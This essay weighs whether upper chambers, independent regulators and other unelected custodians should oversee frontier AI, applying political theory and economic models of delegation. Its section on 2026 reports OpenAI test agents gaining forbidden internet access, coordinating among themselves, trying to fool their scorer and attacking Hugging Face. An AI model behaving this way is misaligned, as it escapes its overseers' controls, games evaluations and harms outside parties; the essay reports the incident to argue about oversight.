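# Unelected and specially trusted bodies, such as upper chambers, as overseers of advanced AI

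## What is a trusted custodian, and why propose one for AI?

A trusted custodian is a body that has a say over a powerful technology because of its members' standing, knowledge or independence, rather than because voters chose them. Judges and central bankers hold power on broadly similar terms in other fields. Some people now want a custodian for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. They want overseers who don't face elections or profit from AI products. The proposed bodies differ in where their power comes from and who could take it away, so an argument for one often doesn't support another.

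The oldest candidate is the upper chamber, the second house of a two-house legislature. Advocates have made the claim most directly for the British House of Lords, whose members, the peers, are not elected. Lord Forsyth, who presides over the House as Lord Speaker, conceded in Hansard Society's *Rewiring politics* (2026) that an entirely appointed chamber is unusual. By his count, voters directly elect the whole upper house in 20 of the world's 78 two-house legislatures, and the others have varying proportions of appointed, directly elected and indirectly elected members. Canada appoints its senators, but Australia and the United States elect theirs, so those two chambers fit the definition only loosely, although six-year terms give their senators some distance from day-to-day politics.

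An independent regulator is a statutory public body that makes or enforces rules without day-to-day direction from ministers. Elected politicians delegate decisions to it and can in principle revoke that delegation. Britain has no such body dedicated to AI, though at least 13 regulators have some remit over it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In the United States, Google has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit frontier models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the country.

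Legislatures also have scrutiny bodies, which are committees or offices that investigate and report, usually without power to command those they investigate. The British Joint Committee on Human Rights, with six members from each House, has taken up AI. The US Congress may also get such a body. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described talk, after that month's midterm elections, of a select panel on AI in the House of Representatives and of a joint committee with the Senate. It also described lobbying by some incoming committee leaders who feared losing jurisdiction. A committee of elected members is not a custodian in the strict sense, but it belongs in the comparison because it could be given the same work.

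Companies have created custodians too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Such a trust gets its power from company documents, not from statute. The remaining candidates are bodies chosen by lot or set up to speak for future people. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, though the role isn't specific to AI. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* sketches a council of randomly selected citizens who would choose a small set of "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave. Developers seeking federal contracts would have to adopt one.

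### Why the question is live in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they obtained both. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of AI, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*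 (2026) that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, and that it traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. In between, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI models also reached systems of the Australian and Canadian governments.

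OpenAI decided for itself how to respond. It called the incident a "warning shot", paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and began to write clearer rules on which of its staff may stop a run or approve a restart. Anthropic also made its own decision to delay training a new model by at least six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a coming scheme to review models before release, which was nominally voluntary, though there was some doubt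 about whether it was voluntary in practice. But choosing a model's customers is a different power from halting its development, and Amodei's November essay was still asking Congress to give the government authority to halt development. A trusted custodian is proposed because company staff and executives still make most of the decisions to release or pause, and they make them under commercial pressure.

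### Four things an overseer does

"Oversight" covers at least four jobs: getting access to information, assessing the risk, delaying or forbidding activities, and being held to account. A body can be good at one and very bad at another.

The Hugging Face investigation is an example of seeing. Three outside researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, after an initial plan for two, and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. This was far more access than outsiders usually get, but it was by invitation. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, kept its own handling of the incident out of scope and could redact anything not already public. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of AI models worth roughly $400,000, and it had so much material to read that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents it described as often unreliable.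 The investigators acknowledged that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected some of their choices in drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Nothing suggests that they hid anything important, but an investigator who depends on being invited back is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of entry. METR had argued in the summer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that companies should log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers should ideally investigate the most serious.

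Any right of entry has limits, however. OpenAI had monitoring software, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But nobody had switched such monitoring on for these tests. An outside body that relied on the company's own records would have had the same gap in its information.

For judging, the clearest example is the AI Security Institute, a British government body set up in 2023 that tests frontier models and studies ways to keep them under control. In November 2026 it advised the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute believed this but was not certain of it, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Such judgements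 need laboratories, staff and money. The same report put the annual budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million, an eighth of the British figure.

People disagree about whether the body that judges AI should also have the power to stop it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended making the AI Security Institute independent but keeping it out of regulation, arguing that a regulatory role would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies may indeed show more to a scientist than to an enforcer. But a body without powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it judges, and a peer complained in the Lords in July 2026 that the institute cannot compel companies to engage with it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister did not contest the point. She defended sector-by-sector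 regulation and promised to legislate where the government saw a need.

Companies have so far mostly kept the power to stop AI development for themselves, as when OpenAI paused training. Proposals to give public bodies that power have come quickly. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block models. In a November essay, Amodei asked for authority to halt any model too powerful to contain easily, and for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train successors. The laws already passed in California, New York and Illinois deal instead with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so they do more to reveal what developers are doing than to stop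 them.

Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No parliament or commission can act that quickly. An outside body's power to stop would have to apply to slower decisions, such as whether a company may begin a training run or release a finished model, and emergency stops would be left to people or software on the spot.

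Answering means having to explain oneself to somebody who can ask awkward questions. For example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in its inquiry into AI, took evidence in public from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and then from Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The committee could question them and report, but it could not order anyone to change a product. The overseer also has to answer to somebody, which is harder to arrange for an unelected body than for a minister because voters cannot remove it. Some designers try to settle this in advance. The Open Rights Group, a British privacy campaign, wants a watchdog that is independent of government and industry, can require audits and block deployments, and is accountable to Parliament. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reported that three British lawmakers supported the plan.

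### Three proposals under one name

Someone who wants an upper chamber to "oversee AI" could mean that it should scrutinise AI policy, supervise a regulator, or itself decide what companies may build. These roles carry very different amounts of power. Evidence that peers are good at improving bills, for instance, supports giving them a role in scrutinising policy, but has little bearing on whether they could license a training run.

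Two Lord Speakers have asked for the House of Lords to scrutinise AI policy, but neither claimed a power for it to make decisions about AI. In 2023, Lord McFall argued in PoliticsHome's *The House of Lords is ideally placed to answer the challenges* that peers were well placed to test AI policy and consider legislation with an eye on the long term. His successor, Lord Forsyth, said explicitly in a July 2026 speech that peers revise and ask the elected House of Commons to think again, and that the Commons has the final say.

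Supervision of a regulator has fewer advocates, and the closest proposals do not go that far. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that could outdo humans at every mental task), has designed an American regulator led by a panel of commissioners with staggered terms. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than half the seats plus one. The Senate would therefore help choose the regulators but would not continuously supervise their work. The Open Rights Group's watchdog would answer to Parliament, which includes both the Commons and the Lords. When the Lords debated Lord Holmes's bill on AI in March 2024, the speech recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) called for a new AI authority, a small body that would look for gaps across the existing regulators, and used the word "custodian"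 for that authority rather than for the House.

Even the peers most worried about AI have not asked for the House of Lords to decide what may be built. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath led a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, asking what plans ministers had to propose one (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He cited as a model the work of Mary Warnock, the philosopher whose committee of inquiry prepared the way for Britain's licensing authority on embryo research. Lord Clement-Jones replied that the Lords committee on AI had recommended a Warnock-style approach eight years earlier, but that it had not been followed (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Warnock's committee was a kind of trusted custodian, but ministers appointed it, and the power to license went to a separate statutory body.

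In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government declined. By the end of November, Burnham's position, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, was that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", with independent experts checking that developers manage the risks. He would let outsiders help examine and assess AI but leave the larger decisions to politicians.

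No country is known to have given its upper chamber the power to decide which AI systems companies may build. Upper chambers do vote on AI laws, and if they voted to ban superintelligence, they would be deciding what may be built. But they would be setting a general rule, normally together with the lower house, and someone else would apply it to particular models.

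## Why entrust AI oversight to people nobody elects?

The two Lord Speakers who want peers to scrutinise AI policy base their case mainly on how peers work. In a 2023 article for PoliticsHome, Lord McFall discussed problems that will outlast any one government, such as climate change and the rise of China, and put AI at the top of the current list. He argued that peers feel much less pressure than MPs from the next election and the day's headlines. Lords committees also work across government departments, which suits a technology that affects defence, schools and workplaces. He also claimed that the House can draw on eminent people from many fields. He seems to have thought it needed more of them, since he asked Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, to reconsider a cap that let the appointments commission recommend only two independent peers a year.

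In a speech to the Hansard Society in July 2026, Lord Forsyth defended an appointed chamber in general, with AI as one example among many. By his account, governments control the Commons timetable so tightly that bills reach the Lords with large parts that MPs never debated. Peers have no time limits, and any of them can get an amendment debated. In the 2024–26 session they agreed more than 2,000 amendments out of more than 11,000. That total is a poor measure of how often peers changed a minister's mind, because the government tables as many as 90% of the amendments that pass, though Forsyth says ministers often do so after accepting a peer's argument. He expects that elections would weaken this scrutiny, because candidates win few votes by promising to revise legislation well, so elected members would turn to constituency work and media appearances. He also said that most peers no longer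 want promotion and can defy their party managers.

Canadians describe the role of their appointed Senate as "sober second thought", a phrase that goes back to John A. Macdonald, the country's first prime minister. For AI, that role would mean making the elected house reconsider a hurried law.

John Redwood, a Conservative peer and former minister, gives a different reason for keeping the House of Lords unelected. In *The role of the Lords* (February 2026), he argues that an upper house elected at the same time as the Commons would duplicate it, and one elected at another time would constantly fight it. He says peers can revise and delay because they accept that they "cannot insist on being right". His post doesn't mention AI, and because it defends a weak chamber, it doesn't support giving custodians the power to halt a training run.

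### Madison and Mill on second chambers

Earlier versions of most of these claims appear in *The Federalist Papers*, the essays in which Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison urged New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. *Federalist 62* argues for a senate partly on the grounds that a large single assembly gives way to sudden passions, and partly on the grounds that members who leave private life for a short term never learn how to make laws. *Federalist 63* (1788), probably by Madison, extends the worry about passion to the public. It warns that passion or the "artful misrepresentations of interested men" may lead people to demand measures that they will soon regret. It argues that a "temperate and respectable body of citizens" should then delay such measures until the public has had time to think.

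This is an argument for delay, since Madison expected the community's considered view to win in the end and thought it should. It fits AI only in part, because he worried about a public in a hurry, and the hurry in AI comes largely from companies and from governments that want the investment. Lobbyists could count as the interested men he warned about, however. *Federalist No. 63*, which some editors credit to Madison and others to Hamilton, also argues that a "numerous and changeable body" cannot care enough about its reputation abroad. A commission of ten people would meet that standard better than the House of Lords, which has more members than the 650-seat Commons. Madison's senators were to be chosen by state legislatures for six-year terms, not appointed for life.

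In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill set "little value" on the check that a second chamber can apply to a democracy with no other checks. He gave little weight to the claim that a second chamber prevents hasty lawmaking, since any decent assembly already deliberates on a bill several times. He was more persuaded by the argument that having nobody else to consult harms anyone who holds power. If there had to be a second chamber, he wanted one of people who had held high office, such as senior judges, generals and former ministers.

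But Mill did value expertise. He argued in an earlier chapter that lawmaking needs long study more than almost any other intellectual work, and that a large assembly does it badly. He proposed that a small expert commission draft laws, which Parliament would then accept or reject. That arrangement is closer to a specialist AI agency accountable to an elected parliament than to a House of Lords with final authority.

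### Promises that a government cannot cheaply break

A separate argument for unelected overseers comes from economics, and it doesn't depend on their being wise. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one when it is time to carry it out. They called this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences. People build anyway, because they know that the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing. Even a competent and honest government can't make people believe its announcement.

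The remedy is a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the promiser has given up the power to break it easily. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff applied the idea to monetary policy, arguing that society does better under an independent central banker who dislikes inflation and whom voters cannot overrule afterwards (summarised in Alesina and Tabellini, 2004, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*). In the 1990s the political scientist Giandomenico Majone extended this reasoning to regulation. He argued that politicians have short horizons and cannot bind their successors, so they delegate to independent agencies to make their long-term promises believable.

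Suppose a government announces that no company may release a frontier model that fails certain safety tests. Companies then decide how much to spend on passing. Two years later, with an election close, a leading company finishes a model that fails. If ministers block it, the government immediately loses investment and good headlines, whereas any harm from release is uncertain and would probably come after the election. Ministers grant an exemption. But the company and its rivals could foresee this when they set their budgets, so they all spent less on safety from the start. Even ministers with no election to fight would feel some of this temptation, because once the model exists and the money has been spent, they may sincerely think it better to let people use it.

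If the power to grant the exemption lies instead with officials who serve fixed terms and gain nothing from favourable news coverage, ministers would have to change the law in public to overrule them. Companies would then have more reason to believe that the tests will be enforced. The example is hypothetical, and central banks had two advantages that an AI agency would lack. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, but no comparable figure exists for the safety of a frontier model, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agency was keeping its promise. It is also easier to write a rule worth keeping for ten years for prices than for a technology that may make the tests obsolete within a year.

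The commitment is also only as strong as it is hard to repeal. An upper chamber could help here without judging any AI model. If peers can delay a bill that weakens the agency, a government that wants to break the promise needs more time and faces more public argument. Rogoff's central banker, though, works because he is chosen to be more averse to inflation than the public is. The equivalent for AI would be overseers more cautious than the voters, and nobody chooses peers on that basis.

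### A model of when elections help

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole tried to work out when a decision should go to voters, to an elected official or to an official voters cannot remove. They call the last of these a "judge", but say that most of their results also apply to appointed bureaucrats.

The model has two periods, each requiring a choice between two actions. The public believes one action is more likely to be right, and this popular action is right with probability *p*. Officials know which action is right. An official shares the public's interest with probability π and otherwise prefers the wrong action. Officials want to leave a legacy by doing what they prefer, and they also like being in office. An official's wish for office counts as strong if keeping the job for the second period is worth more to her than getting her way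 in the first.

Suppose an official's preferred action is right with probability π = 0.7, the popular action is right with probability *p* = 0.6, and voters do not find out before the election whether the first decision was right. An unaccountable official follows her own preference in both periods, so the expected number of right decisions is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. A direct vote on each decision gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. An elected official who strongly wants to stay in office takes the popular action in the first period, whatever she knows, and is right with probability 0.6. Voters learn nothing about her from this and keep her on. She faces no further election, so in the second period she follows her own preference and is right with probability 0.7. Her total is 1.3, lower than the unaccountable official's because the election made her first decision less likely to be right and did not improve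 her second.

The ranking changes if her wish for office is weak. She now follows her own preference from the beginning, so the first decision is right with probability 0.7. Voters re-elect her only if she took the popular action, because that is some evidence that she shares their interest. There are four possibilities:

- She shares the public's interest and the popular action is right (probability 0.42). She takes it, keeps her job and is right again.
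- She shares the public's interest but the unpopular action is right (0.28). Voters dismiss her for a correct decision, and her successor is right with probability 0.7.
- She does not share the public's interest and the popular action is right (0.18). She takes the unpopular one and loses her job, and her successor is right with probability 0.7.
- She does not share the public's interest and the unpopular action is right (0.12). She takes the popular one, which is wrong, keeps her job and is wrong again.

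The second decision is therefore right with probability 0.42 + 0.196 + 0.126 = 0.742, and the total is 1.442. The elected official comes first by only a small margin because voters in this example throw out a good official more often (28% of the time) than a bad one (18%).

Feedback makes a much bigger difference. Suppose keeping office is worth twice as much to the official as getting her way now, and voters have a better than even chance of learning in time whether she was right. She will then take the right action in the first period even if she would rather not, because that is her best chance of keeping office. Her total rises to 1 + 0.7 = 1.7.

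| Expected right decisions out of two | Unaccountable official | Elected official | Direct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wish for office, no feedback | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Weak wish for office, no feedback | 1.4 | 1.442 | 1.2 |
| Strong wish for office, likely feedback | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Without feedback, then, elections offer a small gain if officials care little about office and a larger loss if they care a lot. On these numbers, voters who cannot tell which sort of official they have would need to be about 70% sure that the official's desire for office is weak before an election became the better choice. The difference between the possible gain and loss grows if the first decision matters more than the second. If it matters ten times as much, as a decision to release a dangerous model might, the unaccountable official scores 7.7, an elected official with a weak desire for office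 scores 7.742, and one with a strong desire scores 6.7. The gain is so small because voters can remove a bad official only after the important decision has been made.

That seems to favour custodians for AI, but Maskin and Tirole reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the most important decisions, which they would give to elected officials. They argue that when a choice is momentous, such as whether to go to war, politicians care more about their legacy than about staying in office, so they stop chasing popularity. This argument rests partly on an assumption about character, and I would not expect it to hold for every leader. It is also less plausible when caution would prevent a disaster, because leaders don't build legacies on disasters that never happened.

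The ranking depends even more heavily on the assumed 0.7 probability that an official shares the public's interest. If the popular action were right with probability 0.8, direct voting would score 1.6, the elected official with a strong wish for office 1.5, and the custodian 1.4. Robert Dahl's objection to rule by the specially qualified also starts from doubt that anyone can identify overseers who share the public's interest.

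Maskin and Tirole reach two further conclusions that apply to life peers. They conclude that unaccountable officials should have less discretion than elected ones, because their decisions don't help voters choose whom to remove. They also find that a risk-averse public should prefer short terms, up to the point where the cost of training newcomers outweighs the benefit. In the example, one custodian who serves both periods gets both decisions wrong with probability 0.3, but appointing a new custodian for each period lowers that to 0.09. Two bad decisions in a row about advanced AI could be much worse than one, which is a reason against appointing its overseers for life.

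Some evidence suggests that elections change officials' behaviour as the model assumes. Maskin and Tirole cite a study by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, which found that people file more employment-discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election. They also cite Besley and Stephen Coate, who found that households pay less for electricity where voters elect the regulator. These findings show that elected and appointed officials behave differently, but not that appointed officials decide better, and many households would prefer the lower electricity prices under elected regulators.

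### Which tasks suit an unelected official?

Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini take a less flattering view of officials, and nobody in their model cares about a legacy. The result of a policy is the sum of an official's ability and effort, *y* = θ + *a*, and the public sees only the total. A politician wants a result good enough to win re-election, while a bureaucrat wants to look as able as possible to professional peers and future employers.

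The difference matters when a task is hard and people vary widely in their talent for it. A good result is then stronger evidence of the bureaucrat's ability, so she works harder to produce one. For the politician, more of the result depends on a talent she can't change, so extra effort improves her chances less and she makes less of it. This is why Alesina and Tabellini, in the first part of the published version (2007), would give technical tasks to bureaucrats. Lord Forsyth praises peers for having no further career to protect, but in this model concern for a career makes an unelected official work. Alesina and Tabellini do allow that pride or reputation might have the same effect, and for some peers it surely does.

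Politicians do better than bureaucrats where the public may change its mind. A constitution or statute has to fix a bureaucrat's mission in advance, and she puts all her effort into it even if the public has come to want something else, while a politician adjusts to what people now want. Politicians also do better where a policy creates losers who need compensation. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of a highway that benefits most people but harms the property owners along the route. An official told to build the best possible road has neither the authority nor much reason to compensate the owners, whereas a politician puts together a package that both sides can accept.

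In Alesina and Tabellini's model, an interest group can influence a politician legally, through campaign contributions, but can influence a bureaucrat only through bribes. This favours the bureaucrat where courts work well. They concede in a footnote that a company can also offer an official a well-paid job later on. AI companies hire from the same small pool of experts that any regulator would need, so this risk may matter more for AI than the main result. The second published part of *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008) still lists large vested interests, along with short-termism and time inconsistency, among the reasons to delegate.

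### Does AI meet the conditions?

AI fits the ‌informational case for delegation well. Few voters can judge whether a test of a model's cyber capabilities is sound, and finding out takes substantial resources, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Maskin and Tirole show that a politician has less reason than an unaccountable official to acquire such knowledge, because she might lose her job by acting on it, while following popular opinion requires no research. But they also separate technical questions from familiar ones that depend on basic values, where the public is more likely to be right. How well a safeguard works is a technical question, but specialists have no special claim to decide how much risk people should accept in return for growth.

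Voters can sometimes learn about a failure long before an election, as when Hugging Face made the July intrusion public within days. But they may learn about a slow loss of control, or a weapon built with a model's help, only when it is too late to vote on it. Even quick feedback depends on somebody investigating and publishing, which companies have little desire to do.

This suggests a role for unelected people that requires much less trust in them. Maskin and Tirole discuss independent evaluation boards, such as America's General Accounting Office, that report on elected officials but make no decisions themselves. Such a board makes voters more likely to learn the truth in time, which in the worked example helps more than any change in who decides. Alesina and Tabellini likewise describe a watchdog who restrains short-sighted politicians merely by telling voters what those politicians are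 doing. An AI commission that could inspect companies and publish its findings might therefore improve ministers' decisions without making any of them. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that the monitor should not face election, because she would then have the same reason as politicians to tell people what they want to hear.

The case for delegating AI policy to unelected bodies looks weakest when it comes to setting goals. The dispute between British lawmakers and their government over banning superintelligence, for example, is about where the country should be heading. People's views may also shift quickly as they see more of what the systems can do, so a commission given its mission in 2026 could be pursuing the wrong goal by 2028. AI will also leave some people worse off, such as workers whose jobs disappear, and compensating them requires taxes and spending that no safety commission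 controls.

Alesina and Tabellini suggest that in cases like this a politician should set and revise the goal, and an independent official should choose the means. Their example is the Bank of England, which sets interest rates to meet the government's inflation target. For AI, Parliament could decide how much danger is acceptable and which activities to forbid, and a specialist body could decide whether a particular AI system meets the standard. I think this is about as much power as the two models justify giving custodians. They would have real power over individual AI systems but no say in whether a country should build superintelligence. This arrangement also fits an independent regulator much better than an upper chamber, whose members have no defined mission and no laboratory.

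Politicians decide what to delegate, though, and they may not divide the work that way. Alesina and Tabellini argue in a companion paper that politicians' criteria have "little if anything to do" with what society would want delegated. Politicians prefer to keep policies that attract campaign contributions, such as trade, and to hand over risky ones so that somebody else takes the blame. By that reasoning, a government would keep the power to favour particular AI companies and leave an independent commission to certify that their models are safe.

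## What would make an unelected overseer legitimate?

A government that found AI overseers wiser than its voters would still have to explain why everyone else should obey them. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, doubted that anyone could do this. He used the term guardianship for rule by a minority that claims special knowledge and virtue, an idea he found in Plato, Confucius and Lenin's theory of the vanguard party. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), he tested the idea on nuclear strategy, where he thought the case for it looked strongest, because few policies are as complex and none could affect more people.

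### Dahl's argument against guardians

Dahl condensed the book for a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985). He began by asking whether a country may threaten a massacre to prevent one, which targets it may aim at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Nuclear planners face these questions, and knowing how missiles work doesn't settle any of them. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small circle who had made American nuclear policy had unusual moral competence, and he suspected that specialising might even have weakened the moral competence they had.

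He then argues that expert knowledge is less useful for governing than it seems. Specialists know one thing well and neglect the rest, no discipline combines moral and practical understanding, and experts often rely on unproven assumptions about how the world works. For example, American planners decided to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. Critics relying on common sense warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads.

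Even with perfect technical knowledge, people would still have to choose between risks. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new flu will kill 600 people if nothing is done. One programme would save 200 people for certain. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, so calculating the average doesn't show which to choose. Most people choose the certain programme, but they switch to the gamble when the same choice is worded differently, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

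The last step of his argument concerns virtue. He says that power tends to corrupt those who hold it, and that people are safe from others only as far as they can protect themselves. He adds that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify, recruit and train guardians, or to remove the ones who fail.

The points about morality and risk apply to AI almost unchanged. Two evaluators could agree on a model's chance of enabling a catastrophe, say one in a thousand, and on how much it would speed up medical research, and still disagree about releasing it. The point about expert error is weaker because the planners who made those mistakes worked for elected presidents, so their record counts against experts under democratic control as well as against guardians. One of Dahl's examples suggests that elected control can be nominal. The official who looked after the briefcase holding America's nuclear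 launch codes, from Johnson's presidency to Carter's, recalled that no president had ever received an update on its contents, though these changed constantly.

Dahl also limits his objection to guardians whose power is not delegated, meaning that the people have given it up for good and could recover it only by revolution. An AI commission that Parliament could abolish next year is not a guardian by that definition. But the argument from credible commitment is that such a body should be hard to abolish, and the harder it is to abolish, the more of Dahl's objection applies.

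### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund agrees with a point Dahl's critics often make, that some people know better than others what a government should do. But he denies that this knowledge gives them any right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

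Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another basis for political authority. He proposes that a justification for power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so a racist's objection to equal rights has no weight. But a mistaken view can still qualify, so an atheist need not accept laws that rest on Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true.

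This is a problem for an expert AI commission, because well-informed people disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and whoever appoints the commission has to decide whose expertise counts. If the appointing minister picks researchers who expect catastrophe, or researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, a reasonable citizen can doubt that they are the experts. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan for Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund said it is enough that some reasonable citizens could have such doubts, whether or not he shares them.

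Caplan pointed out that a majority bosses people about just as a panel of economists with a power of review would. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that bosses can be legitimate and that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer, so he doesn't rule out unelected people giving orders.

Estlund's own model of legitimate authority is an unelected body, the criminal jury. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. Estlund's explanation is that evidence, cross-examination, equal chances for both sides and joint deliberation make a trial more likely than a coin toss to find the truth, and that people with very different outlooks can see this. The verdict therefore binds, within limits, even when it is mistaken. He thinks democratic laws bind for the same reason, although there may be a wiser procedure that not everyone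 could reasonably accept.

An AI custodian could copy much of this by hearing the company and its critics on equal terms, testing the evidence in front of both and publishing its reasons. It would then ask people to trust a procedure they can inspect, which is easier to defend than asking them to trust its members' wisdom. But a jury decides whether somebody broke a law that others made, while a commission without a legal standard to apply would also be making the law.

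### Keeping politicians away from some decisions

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, offers a more positive defence of unelected bodies. He argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) that democracy has an electoral side and a contestatory side, so people must be able to choose their government and to challenge what it does. Few would call a country democratic if it held faultless elections but had no viable opposition or independent judges.

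Pettit's *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) uses electoral boundaries as an example. Legislators who draw their own constituencies will be tempted to draw them to suit themselves, so an independent electoral commission does it instead. Pettit would extend the idea to public spending that favours marginal seats, which a commission might have to review and approve. His argument is that commissioners have less at stake in that particular decision than politicians do, not that they are better people.

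Governments have a stake in AI too. They want AI companies' investment, and some use those companies' models for defence and intelligence. A minister deciding whether to block a model that the army relies on is somewhat like an MP drawing the boundaries of her own constituency. Pettit's argument would support taking that decision away from the minister, but not every decision about AI. The argument also fits constituency boundaries better than AI safety, because people broadly agree on what makes a boundary fair.

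Democracy also requires that people be able to contest the custodian's decisions. Pettit counts people as unfree if somebody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, so a benevolent commission that nobody could challenge would still dominate the people under it. A company would surely go to court if the commission blocked its model. People who fear an approved model are less organised and poorer, and they would need a right to challenge approvals too, or all the pressure on the commission would come from companies.

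### Tucker's tests and a power to stop a model

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may properly hand authority to officials it has insulated from politics. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) sums up Tucker's answer as a clear but limited mandate, transparency and explicit limits on what is delegated. Tucker's own tests are more detailed. They are paraphrased below, each applied to a commission that could forbid the release of a frontier model.

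1. Politicians can specify the goal. "Keep AI safe" fails this test. "Block any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon" comes much closer, though somebody must still define "substantial".
2. The public's preferences about the goal are reasonably stable, and missing it would be costly to society. Hardly anyone will come round to favouring home-made pandemics. Opinions about how fast AI should advance are much less settled.
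3. Politicians would struggle to keep the promise themselves. AI passes, for the reasons given earlier about exemptions and elections.
4. The agency's tools can be expected to work, and there are experts outside it who can criticise how it uses them. An order not to release works on a company within the country's reach. It does little about a foreign developer, and nothing about a model that anyone can already download. Outside experts exist, but many of them work for the companies.
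5. The agency will not have to make major choices about values, or about who gains and who loses. A commission that applies a narrow standard on weapons mostly passes. One that decides whether a country should do without superintelligence plainly fails.
6. The legislature is able to oversee the agency and, separately, to judge whether the whole arrangement is working. A committee of MPs can question commissioners, but it would need technical staff of its own to know whether the answers were any good.
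7. Society can reward the officials with esteem for sticking to their task. Central bankers get some of this. A commissioner who blocks a popular model may never be able to show that she prevented anything.

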